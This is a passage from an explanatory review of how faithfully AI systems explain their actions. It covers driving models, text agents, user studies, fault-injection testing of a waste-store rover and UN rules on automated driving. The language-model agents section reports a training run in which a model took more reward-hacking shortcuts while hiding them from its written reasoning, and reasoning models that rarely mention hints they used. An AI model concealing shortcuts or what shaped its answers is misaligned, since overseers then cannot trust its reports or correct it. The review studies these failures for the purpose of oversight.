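They also checked whether the original, unedited reasoning matched the path. If a model wrote that it would move left, did its path end on the left? These are the results for three of the models on a set of 349 real driving events, with the edits shown as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras:

| Model | Rewriting the decision | Deleting the text | Path ended on the stated side |
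|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Less than 1% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its text, including in 187 of 202 scenes from a second dataset. But deleting the text moved the path much more than reversing its meaning did. The path seems to depend more on having some text in that position than on what the text says. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both the text and the path and make them agree even if neither affects the other. In the fourth model, ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

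Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its reasons, but its path ended on the stated side less than half the time. Across all scenes, the typical end points of its "left" and "right" paths differed by only 1 cm, compared with about 7 m for AutoVLA on the second dataset. The model also drove almost the same path without any text, so it did not need a reason to follow that path, although a contrary reason could push the car off it.

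Two features of the test may exaggerate the problem. A good driving model should rely on its cameras more than its own text, so it is partly desirable that changing the text has a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. The direction test also looks only at where the path ends, so it would count a contradiction if a car nudged right to pass a truck on a road that bends left. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which studies how to check reasons against paths while a car is driving, identifies the same difficulty, which is that the text often describes movement relative to the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. Neither point explains why AutoVLA and ORION responded so little to the meaning of their text.

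In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the images and ran the model again. The new text consistently left out the erased object, so the models were not simply making up the objects they named. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its path stayed almost exactly the same.

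Foutter and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared two versions of Alpamayo, before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 driving samples. A human annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often predicted better paths even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse. They then trained a model using a separate critic that rewarded consistency between the image, each step of reasoning and the path. It scored 4% higher on their measure of faithfulness than the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions. In rare artificial scenes, it was 1.6 times as responsive to changes as a leading existing model, so training can probably narrow the gap.

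### Language-model agents

Agents that work entirely in text show a related pattern. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a language model find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction, to see which one it favoured at that moment. The favoured direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where they could identify when the model stated its choice in writing, its preference had settled before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier.

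The earlier part of the model's reasoning apparently helped to make the decision, while much of the later part came after the decision. The model changed its preference six times on average before settling, and when the team gave it the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed that text. An investigator who reads "so I will go left" shouldn't assume that the sentences just before it determined the choice. In three failures that the team examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and chose that direction anyway.

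A model's explanation can also omit what actually influenced its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models that used a hint in the question mentioned it in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites tests of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method mattered more than model size. An engineer therefore can't assume one model's score applies to another.

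Training can make omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning as well. Google's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

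Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. For the same reason, a company that trained its rover to write explanations inspectors liked might make the explanations more agreeable without changing the rover's behaviour.

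Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it predicts what happens when somebody changes the supposed cause. In one case, a model misread a short program that picked a random number and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The suspected cause was the misleading names of the program's inputs, "max" and "min". After the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. A complete investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2.

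They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another AI predict the effects of such changes better than the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one led to the other.

### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In the first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

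| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, and the explanation only made them more confident.

The result was very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people answered questions with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%. The explanations also helped people correct the AI's mistakes, though they still corrected fewer than half (47.5%, compared with 27.5% without explanations).

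One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a written argument against a written question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. The studies also used different AI models, so the LSAT explanations may simply have been better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports the idea that checking matters. In its question-answering task, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

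Other studies differ on whether explanations raise people's confidence. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), explanations raised both accuracy and confidence by about a quarter or more, but only 20 volunteers took part. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a larger experiment, found no effect on confidence, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 with or without explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces, summaries of them and explanations written afterwards all led people to trust wrong answers. An explanation's effect evidently depends on the task and on what people can check, so a good result with office workers or students is weak evidence about operators in a nuclear store.

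Wrong explanations can also make people trust a system too little. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated rides in a driverless car. People rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. Willingness to rely on the car fell from 3.65 with accurate explanations to 1.60 with the most serious errors, on a scale of 1 to 10, according to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment.

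These passengers could compare the explanation with the road, but people who need an AI's help with a puzzle often can't tell when its explanation is wrong. The rover's operator is in between, and can look at the camera picture but can see the monitor's reading only if the rover sends it.

### Checking explanations against the record

Every explanation should be checked against events that the explaining program did not record. If the rover reports that it stopped because of a drum ahead, the log should contain a stop command from the planner, issued before the brakes came on. In the history with the faulty sensor, the log contains the planner's command to continue and the monitor's command to brake, so the explanation is false. The recorder must receive these commands directly from the planner and the monitor, because if the explaining program supplied them, the same mistake could appear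 in both the explanation and the log.

The rule also applies to what an explanation leaves out. If a software agent takes a shortcut and does not mention it in its reasoning, a complete record of the files it changed can still reveal the shortcut. But a log cannot reveal a cause that nobody recorded, and a faulty sensor can put the same false reading in both the log and the explanation.

A harder problem is an explanation that fits every recorded event and is still unfaithful. Foutter and colleagues describe this limit formally. They divide a driving model's output into a description of the scene, a justification, a decision and a path, then check five pairs for consistency:

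F = R(image, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, decision) × R(decision, path) × R(justification, path)

Each R is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so a single inconsistency makes F zero. If the path results from the reasoning and the checks are reliable, F must be 1. But F can also be 1 when the model computes its path in some other way and the text happens to fit. AutoVLA comes close to this case, since its paths usually matched the direction in its text, but reversing the text had little effect on them.

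The same could happen on the rover. Suppose it reports stopping for a drum, the picture shows a drum, and the log contains the detection followed by the planner's command to stop. The detector may have responded to a yellow line painted on the floor beside the drum. Every record agrees with the explanation, so an engineer would discover the mistake only by covering the line and running the detector again, or by seeing the rover stop at a yellow line with no drum beside it.

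## How do explainability requirements constrain testing?

An engineer who covers the yellow line and reruns the detector is testing why the rover stopped. Most tests check only that the machine stopped. Suppose a tester puts a drum across the rover's route and requires the rover to stop at least 1 m away. The detector misses the drum, but a glitch in the safety monitor's sensor produces a reading below 1 m while the rover is still 3 m away, and the monitor brakes. The rover passes only by luck, because the same sensor might read too high on the next run.

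If the contract also requires an explanation, the tester has to check whether the stop had the right cause and whether the rover reported the cause it really had. A run can pass one check and fail the other:

| What happened | The rover's message | Stopped in time? | Right cause? | True message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner stopped for a detected drum | "Planner: drum detected" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
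| The planner stopped for a detected drum | "Monitor: reading below 1 m" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The monitor's sensor glitched | "Planner: drum detected" | Yes | No | No |
| The monitor's sensor glitched | "Monitor: reading of 0.84 m" | Yes | No | Yes |

All four runs pass an outcome test, but the two false messages fail the rover's 99% requirement for naming the component that triggered the stop. The last run is easy to misjudge because the stop had a bad cause but the message reported it accurately. The tester should therefore reject the sensor and accept the explanation program.

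### The right tests for the right reason

The idea of testing reasons draws heavily on two papers on automated vehicles. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) recommended separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions, as the rover's monitor does. They also recommended fault injection as an efficient way to test rare situations. Testers deliberately introduce a fault and see how the system responds.

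In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) considered components whose design is implicit in their training data. Such a component has no written design to check it against, so it may pass a test for the wrong reason. Koopman and Wagner proposed "observability points" in the architecture to help ensure that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason".

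Koopman and Wagner also wanted testers to separate goals that a single test campaign often mixes, such as checking the requirements, the model of the environment and the vehicle's behaviour. If the rover misses a drum in simulation, the detector may be poor, or the simulated drum may reflect light differently from a real one. A more realistic test can show which is the cause, and Koopman and Wagner would use such tests to check the simplifications in less realistic ones.

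Testing practice has changed slowly. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) surveyed testers and found that the most common way to test a whole driving system was black-box testing, which judges a system only from its inputs and outputs. Its usage rate was 90%. Some of these testers may also look inside the system, but black-box results alone cannot distinguish the four runs in the table. Of the respondents who tested modules individually, 70% tested perception and 65% planning, but only 27% tested control.

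Testers can learn a little about why a system acted, without inspecting its internals, by comparing its behavior across related tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports autopilots that passed one test case but failed a less critical or logically equivalent one. If the rover stops for a drum at full speed because it detected the drum, it should also stop at half speed. A failure at half speed would suggest that the earlier stop had some other cause, though the tester would have to inspect the rover's internals to find it.

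### Observable interfaces

To check a reason, a tester needs to read what each component sent to the next. *SafePlanner* (2026), which concerns the planner in the Apollo driving system, notes that planning failures often emerge over several frames. Finding the responsible part is slow and imprecise if the tester cannot see the planner's internal states. Likewise, a tester who can read only the rover's chosen route sees that it turned late, but not that the planner assumed the rover had 1.5 m of room.

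The need to test a system's reasons limits the choice of design. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that many debugging techniques assume access to internal modules, which only a modular system has. A buyer who wants to test reasons should therefore choose a modular system or require an end-to-end one to produce intermediate outputs that testers can check.

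### Complete logs that engineers can replay

No one can tell from a log alone whether it is complete. If a program reports that no actions went unlogged, either none did or the program couldn't detect them. Goujon (2026) makes this point in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, which proposes a design for software agents that run companies' computer systems. Goujon would compare the log with a separate record kept by the systems on which the agents act.

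The rover's testers could similarly check the log against footage from an outside camera. If the camera films 40 stops and the log contains 39, the log is incomplete, whatever the recorder reports.

The log must also contain enough information to replay a run with its original timing. In the history with the late detection, the replay program has to deliver the detection a second late, as in the original run. If it delivers each message as soon as the planner can accept it, the fault disappears and the test passes.

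Replay is also limited once engineers change the software, because the recording can't reflect the vehicle's new actions. If a repaired planner turns sooner, the recorded pictures still show the aisle from the old path, so from then on the planner receives views it would never have had. The mapping study identifies this feedback between a vehicle's actions and what it senses next as a key difficulty in debugging. Replay can show whether the new planner makes a better decision at the moment of the fault, but engineers need a simulator or a real run to see what happens afterwards.

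### Faults with a known cause

Testers may have no known correct answer to check an explanation against. On an ordinary patrol, nobody may ever find out whether the detector responded to a drum, a shadow or dust on the lens. The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues warns that complete "ground truth" may be unavailable in partly unpredictable settings. In one of its examples, a system identifies a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road, and someone can mark that explanation wrong only if they notice the picture.

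Fault injection supplies the missing answer because the tester chose the cause. For the rover, the answer sheet might begin like this:

| Injected fault | Component that should trigger the stop | Where the trouble began |
|---|---|---|
| A false obstacle in the detector's report | Planner | Detector's output |
| Monitor's reading held at 0.84 m | Monitor | Monitor's sensor |
| Detections delayed by one second | Monitor | Connection between detector and planner |
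| Drums shown 0.5 m too far away on the map | Monitor | Map |
| Monitor's power cut | None, if the brakes close by themselves | Monitor's power supply |

The operator's message should match the middle column, and an investigator should be able to determine the last column from the log. The contract also has a gap, shown in the final row. If the triggering component is defined as the one that issued the first command to stop, a stop without any command has no correct answer.

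The tester should also run each scene without the fault. If the rover still stops, the injected fault didn't cause the stop, and the answer sheet lists the wrong cause.

Tests should include faults that first appear in a different component from the one where they began. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026) describes HINT, a program that identifies the faulty module after a driving system fails. HINT was more accurate than methods that flag abnormal outputs, mainly because it checks each suspected fault against evidence from the run. Its few errors were mostly between neighbouring modules, often when a fault from an earlier module first appeared in planning or control. An explanation program that attributed each failure to whichever component looked abnormal would do well on easy faults but badly on faults that began elsewhere.

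Testers also need to inject faults into every path that leads to a fail-safe, including paths the system takes by mistake. The Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it because its software had classified a frontal collision as a side impact. Injecting that misclassification in a simulator would have triggered the same response, which a test using only correctly classified collisions would have missed.

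### Why 299 faults?

Suppose the rover names the right component in exactly 99% of unplanned stops, the minimum in its contract, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets n in a row right is then 0.99ⁿ. This is just above 5% for 298 trials and just below for 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A rover with lower accuracy would be even less likely to get a perfect score. If the rover gets all 299 right, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least 99% accurate. The 95% confidence means that a rover below the standard would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

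This is a hard test to pass, even for a rover that meets the requirement. Allowing a few errors makes it fairer but takes more trials:

| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 99.5% | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The parties have to choose a row before testing starts. A supplier who repeated the 299 trials until one set came out perfect would have about a 64% chance of getting a perfect set within 20 attempts, even with a rover that was right only 99% of the time. For this reason, Goujon wants the measure, the target and the number of trials published in advance. The statistical method should be published in advance too, because the more cautious interval that Goujon uses for most targets would require 381 perfect trials, not 299.

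Counting results separately for the planner and the monitor doubles the minimum to 598 trials. At ten minutes each, the trials would take about 100 hours.

If a simulator and the rover's software are deterministic, repeating one fault 299 times from the same starting point amounts to a single trial. To make the trials independent, the tester has to vary the place, the light, the size of the fault and when it begins.

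The faults must also resemble those of real use, in kind and in proportion. Suppose the tester injects only sudden sensor failures, and the rover explains them all correctly. In the waste store, a fifth of unplanned stops come from sensors that drift slowly, and the rover explains only half of those. Its accuracy in use is then

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

The rover would have passed all 299 trials and would still be wrong ten times as often as the contract allows. The arithmetic was correct, but the trials had a different mixture of faults from the one the rover would meet in service. Its builders can only estimate the real mixture before then, perhaps from maintenance records and the logs of similar machines, so they should revise the estimate once the rover has logs of its own.

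### The debris-removal robot

Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, ran tests of this kind on a real machine. Their system was a spacecraft with a camera, a robotic arm and a two-fingered gripper, designed to catch a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pull it closer. The software was almost complete when they began.

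They modelled the components and the data passing between them, then split one piece of software into an image processor and a grasp selector. This let them write requirements for each part and monitor what passed between the two.

They started with two system-level requirements. The spacecraft had to grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and it must not collide with the target. From these they derived more detailed ones, for a total of 20. They wrote them in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English with set places for the component, the conditions, the timing and the required response. FRET then translates each sentence into temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events. The requirement to capture the target at the best grasping point became

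■ (grasp ⇒ near)

The black box symbol means "at every moment so far", so the rule requires the gripper to be near the chosen point whenever it grasps. This rules out a grip that held by luck in the wrong place, which a test of the outcome alone would accept.

The team checked the requirements in several ways:

| Method | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 5 | The filtered image is never empty; the selector chooses the best candidate; it raises a flag if there is no candidate |
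| Runtime monitors | 8, one of them also proved | Contact point, pulling distance and grip force |
| Neither | 3 | The camera is at least 0.5 m away; the target is motionless; the arm follows its planned path |

The other five were either broad headings or more detailed versions of a requirement that the team monitored.

To prove properties of the image processor and grasp selector, the team translated both from Python into Dafny, a language with tools for such proofs. All the proofs succeeded, but they cover only the translation, which differs from the Python code. The team had to write simplified versions of some library functions, and Dafny uses exact real numbers where a robot's computer rounds.

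The translation also contains fallbacks that matter for explanation. For example, if no grasp meets the ideal score, the program returns the first one in its list. A successful grip would look the same either way, so the log should record whether the selected grasp met the ideal score or was the fallback.

The runtime monitors checked logs after each run instead of watching live. In a simulator, the robot met the monitored requirements. On a physical testbed with two robot arms, it initially broke two:

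| Requirement | In simulation | On the hardware | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 m | Met | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
| Grip with a force of 180 N | Met | The gripper could not always reach 180 N, its maximum | 100 to 180 N |

(The article lists the pulling distance in metres but discusses it in centimetres, and its sample log entry has no unit. The rover's log should include units.)

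Both revisions seem sensible. A requirement to use a gripper's maximum force leaves no margin, and the team based the new range on experiments. But runs that helped set a limit are weak evidence that the robot meets it, so a customer should ask for new runs.

The team injected one fault by reducing the grip force to 40 N. The target slipped out during the pull, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported violations. The monitors worked, but the test was easy because one of them measured the quantity the team had changed. The single fault also triggered two alarms, and an investigator would have to infer from the order of events in the log that the weak grip let the target slip, which spoiled the pull.

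The study also injected only one fault, far fewer than 299. It is good evidence that engineers can turn requirements into working checks on a nearly finished robot, and that requirements that held in simulation can fail on hardware. It provides little evidence of how often the checks would identify the right cause.

### When instrumentation alters the timing

The debris robot's monitors came from ROSMonitoring, a tool that intercepts messages between a robot's programs and modifies the programs if necessary. Intercepting a message may delay it. If a monitor delayed the rover's detections by 100 milliseconds, the rover would travel another 5 cm before the planner received them. In a test for late messages, the monitor itself would have caused the delay.

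Monitoring can also hide a fault. Two programs may clash only when both use the same map at the same instant, as when the navigation program deleted its old map too soon. A monitor that slightly slows one of them could prevent the clash throughout testing, and the clash would return when engineers remove the monitor before delivery.

Farrell and colleagues analysed the debris robot's logs afterwards, so the analysis didn't slow the robot, although recording the messages still takes some time. For the rover, the simplest solution is to leave the test instruments in place after delivery, so that the machine in service has the same timing as the one that passed the tests. If the instruments have to be removed, the tester should repeat some of the runs without them and compare the times of each command and of the wheels stopping with those from the original runs.

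### Questions before field tests

Engineers can test some of the rover's reasons before any field test. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest querying each safety rule in turn during simulated dry runs.

To test the 1 m rule, a tester could ask the rover about one waypoint 0.9 m from a drum and another 1.1 m away. The rover should reject the nearer one and accept the other. The test includes an allowed waypoint because software that refused every instruction would pass a test made only of forbidden waypoints. The tester also needs to check the rover's reason for rejecting the nearer waypoint. If the reason is a low battery, the answer is right but doesn't show that the rover would follow the 1 m rule on a full charge.

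Dry runs are a good first step because they take seconds and endanger nobody, but they can't replace tests with injected delays and sensor faults.

### A random audit of agents' actions

Software agents may carry out thousands of actions that nobody watches. Goujon proposes an audit in three steps:

1. Choose a sample size, then draw that many of the agents' autonomous actions at random.
2. Extract the trace of each one, including the agents' messages, their written reasoning and the record of the policy decision that allowed the action.
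3. Ask an operator who did not follow the events to answer three questions from the trace alone: why the agent acted, which options it discarded and which policy authorised the action.

Operators try to reconstruct a sample of the agents' actions. The agents pass if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share reconstructed unambiguously is above 85%. Operators would have to reconstruct at least 39 of 40 actions, or 180 of 200.

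The audit is attractive because the developers can't choose the examples and the operator can't fill gaps in the trace from memory of the incident. However, Goujon only proposes the audit and reports no measurements.

An unambiguous reconstruction may still be wrong, since a trace can contain a clear but false reason. Auditors could detect this by including some actions whose causes they had arranged themselves. Random sampling will also tend to miss rare actions. If one action in 1,000 involves a fail-safe, a sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing none, so auditors should draw a separate sample of fail-safe actions.

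### Testing with the intended audience

To test whether operators understand the rover's messages, a tester could inject faults, show operators the resulting messages, and ask what they would do next. The correct response to a faulty monitor sensor is to call for a repair, so an operator who would restart the rover has misunderstood the message or found it unconvincing. Some messages should be deliberately wrong, to test whether operators check them against the camera picture.

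User studies of explanations are usually small. Luckcuck and colleagues mention two, with 30 and 38 participants, and an earlier study of their own, with 16 participants, on what people in nuclear environments want to know. In the 38-person study, participants may have preferred causal explanations because these were longer and more detailed than the alternatives. A fair comparison would use explanations of equal length and detail.

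Even if all 30 participants responded correctly, the true error rate could be almost 10%, by the same arithmetic as the 299 trials. A waste store probably employs fewer than 30 rover operators. Asking each of them about ten messages gives more data, but the answers aren't independent, because someone who misreads one message about the monitor will probably misread the next. For a group this small, it may be more useful to find out why an operator misunderstood a message than to estimate the error rate.

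### Testing again after a change

The results of the 299 trials apply only to one version of the rover in one kind of environment. Farrell and colleagues note in the workshop report that conditions outside the original assumptions can invalidate earlier test results. New lighting in the waste store could invalidate these results even if the software stayed the same.

Repeating every trial after every update would be expensive, so the workshop report recommends architectures that let engineers recheck only what a change affects. If an update alters only the program that composes the rover's messages, engineers can replay the logs from all earlier trials through the new program without moving the rover. A new detector requires more work because its output affects the planner and its speed affects the timing of every later message.

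Reusing the same trials may lead developers who know the 299 faults to adjust the explanation program until it handles only those faults. Tests of each new version should therefore include some faults that its developers haven't seen.

### How much testing is enough?

The workshop report also calls for explicit testability requirements, so that the finished system supports explanation and diagnosis. For the rover, these might require every component to publish its output with a timestamp. They might also require a test mode in which an engineer can delay a message or hold the monitor's reading at a chosen value. The test mode would be a hazard, because falsifying the monitor's reading during an ordinary patrol could cause a collision. The builders could require a physical key to switch the mode on, and could mark every log record made while it is active.

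The report leaves open how many tests are enough and what meaningful coverage would be. The figure of 299 trials is only the number of samples a tester needs from a mixture of faults that somebody has already chosen. With five kinds of fault in each of the rover's three components, there are 15 single faults and 75 pairs of faults in different components. Testing each of these 90 cases 299 times would take 26,910 runs, or about six months of continuous testing at ten minutes a run, and would still leave out every combination of three faults.

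Testers have to omit most combinations, and generating more tests automatically may not solve the problem. *SafePlanner* notes that existing methods often produce redundant cases that never reach the deeper branches of a planner's logic. Testers can check which of the planner's rules the tests have used, but they have no equivalent list of the ways a detector, a planner and a monitor can cause errors in one another.

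## What do regulators require?

A buyer can write a figure such as 99% into the contract for one rover, but a regulator has to write rules for every manufacturer's cars or aircraft, often before anyone knows how future models will work. Such rules can require an explanation of what a system did, a record of what it did, a fail-safe, or evidence that the system is safe enough. Most current rules require some mixture of the last three and leave investigators to work out the explanation. Rules also differ in who gets information under them, and one that gives an approval authority a thorough account of a car can give no information to a pedestrian the car has hit.

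### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (ERTICO, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Both regulations apply to systems that do all of the driving within their operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed them for. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the two have the same technical requirements but different legal routes.

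Under No. 185, a national authority approves a type of vehicle and other participating countries recognise the approval. No. 26 must first pass through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the underlying agreement, including the United States, should start the process of adopting all or part of No. 26. A country that finds it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons in writing.

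UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which describes the January draft, set out most of the duties:

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited processes for managing safety over the system's whole life | Evidence |
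| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the test tools are credible | Evidence |
| Safety case | Give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can do all of the driving safely | Evidence |
| Fallback | Bring the vehicle to a safer state when the system cannot carry on | Fail-safe |
| In-service reporting | Report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities | Record |
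| Data Storage System for Automated Driving | Store safety-relevant data in or from the vehicle | Record |

The system must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks.

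None of these duties is a general duty to explain the car's behaviour. The closest thing to one is in the guidance that accompanies the rules, for which the engineering body SAE proposed a note on collisions during a manufacturer's approval testing. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and provide an explanation. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show how it had dealt with the causes before approval. The explanation would go to the authority, and collisions after approval would fall under in-service reporting instead. The guidance cannot add obligations to the rules, so its force depends on how authorities read the rules.

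The fallback rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. If that person fails to respond, or if the feature doesn't need one, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" by itself. Late amendments replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", avoiding the word "minimal", which Koopman had criticised.

The drafting group left rules on remote assistance and connectivity for later. Leaving out remote assistance is a large omission, because it played a part in Waymo's stoppages during the San Francisco power cut.

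### What the recorder has to store

In a car without a driver, as SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) observes, the driving system may be the only witness to a collision. The UN rules therefore require a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* divides its contents into two kinds:

| Kind of data | When the system records it | Contents |
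|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped events | Someone switches the feature on or off, the car leaves its operational design domain, or the fallback begins | What happened, and when |
| Time series | Around a trigger such as a collision | The car's movements and sensor information |

The group responsible for recorders reported in May that both rules had general requirements in the main text and this guidance in annexes. The recorded events show whether a person or the system was driving, which courts will often have to decide.

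The time series also includes visual images. In April 2026 the recorder group agreed to make them mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it, and the drafting group accepted this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted final amendments in May that inserted the word "mandatory" and removed the remaining brackets around provisional text, and the forum adopted No. 185 with those amendments in June. The 7-second window therefore almost certainly became law, although the summaries of the final amendments include only the requirement for images, not the window.

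A seven-second recording would have covered the whole approach in the Tempe crash, but images alone would not have shown that the software discarded the woman's earlier positions.

The recording window after the trigger is tighter. The Cruise car came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, so a recording that stopped at 7 seconds would have shown most of the dragging but not its end.

An investigator would also learn little about the rover's late detection from a recorder built to this design, because there was no collision. The log would contain a time-stamped entry for the fallback, but not necessarily a time series. The guidance does not list when messages between components arrived or the reasons for decisions among the data to record, although the fourth investigator level of IEEE 7001 requires those reasons.

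The recorder's second phase mainly concerns near misses like this. In March 2026 the recorder group concluded that it still had to clarify what a near miss was and what recording one would contribute to safety. Defining a near miss is hard because a threshold low enough to include the rover's stop might also include all firm braking in city traffic. The second phase was on the agenda for an October meeting in Berlin.

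According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of further guidance, anyone with the right to retrieve the data should be able to do so through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data is in the car or elsewhere. Under the same guidance, the car's display should show when the feature was switched on and off, but access to the exact times should be limited to protect privacy.

### When the UN rules take effect

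Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The formal notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so, and without enough objections the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the day that period ends (United Nations, 2026). UN News reported that the new framework would enter into force in roughly a month, which was wrong for No. 185.

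The June vote established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 with no waiting period, but the regulation doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. A carmaker in the United States, for example, has no new duties under it until the federal regulator acts.

Both texts will probably change soon. The drafting group has asked for a mandate to amend them, and its list of provisions to improve includes the recorder, in-service reporting and the safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

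### Ordinary crash recorders

Most new cars in Europe already carry a simpler device called an event data recorder, which UN Regulation No. 160 covers. It stores a few seconds of numerical data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. The data show what happened to the car and how the driver used the controls.

| | Ordinary crash recorder | Recorder for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How did the car move, and did its safety equipment work? | Was the system driving, and what did it do? |
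| Recorded without a crash? | Only in limited cases | Yes, for events such as a fallback |
| Date and time | Excluded | Included |
| Images | None | Mandatory around a trigger |

The text of No. 160 on EUR-Lex also excludes the car's identification number, its location and information about the driver. These exclusions protect privacy, but without a date and time, an investigator cannot match the recording to traffic camera footage or another car's log.

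No. 160 is stricter than the draft standard for the ethical black box in one respect. If a sensor has failed, the recorder must store that fact, which avoids the ambiguity of the zeros in the exoskeleton's log.

### China's national rule

China's rules on how a car must stop go further than the UN texts. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told GRVA that the national rule would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

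GlobalAutoRegs summarises the fallback rules for cars at levels 3 and 4 of driving automation. If the user of a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes, aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. If a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside, the car may stop in its lane. The user cannot use automated driving again until the car is restarted. Level 4 cars must meet similar requirements.

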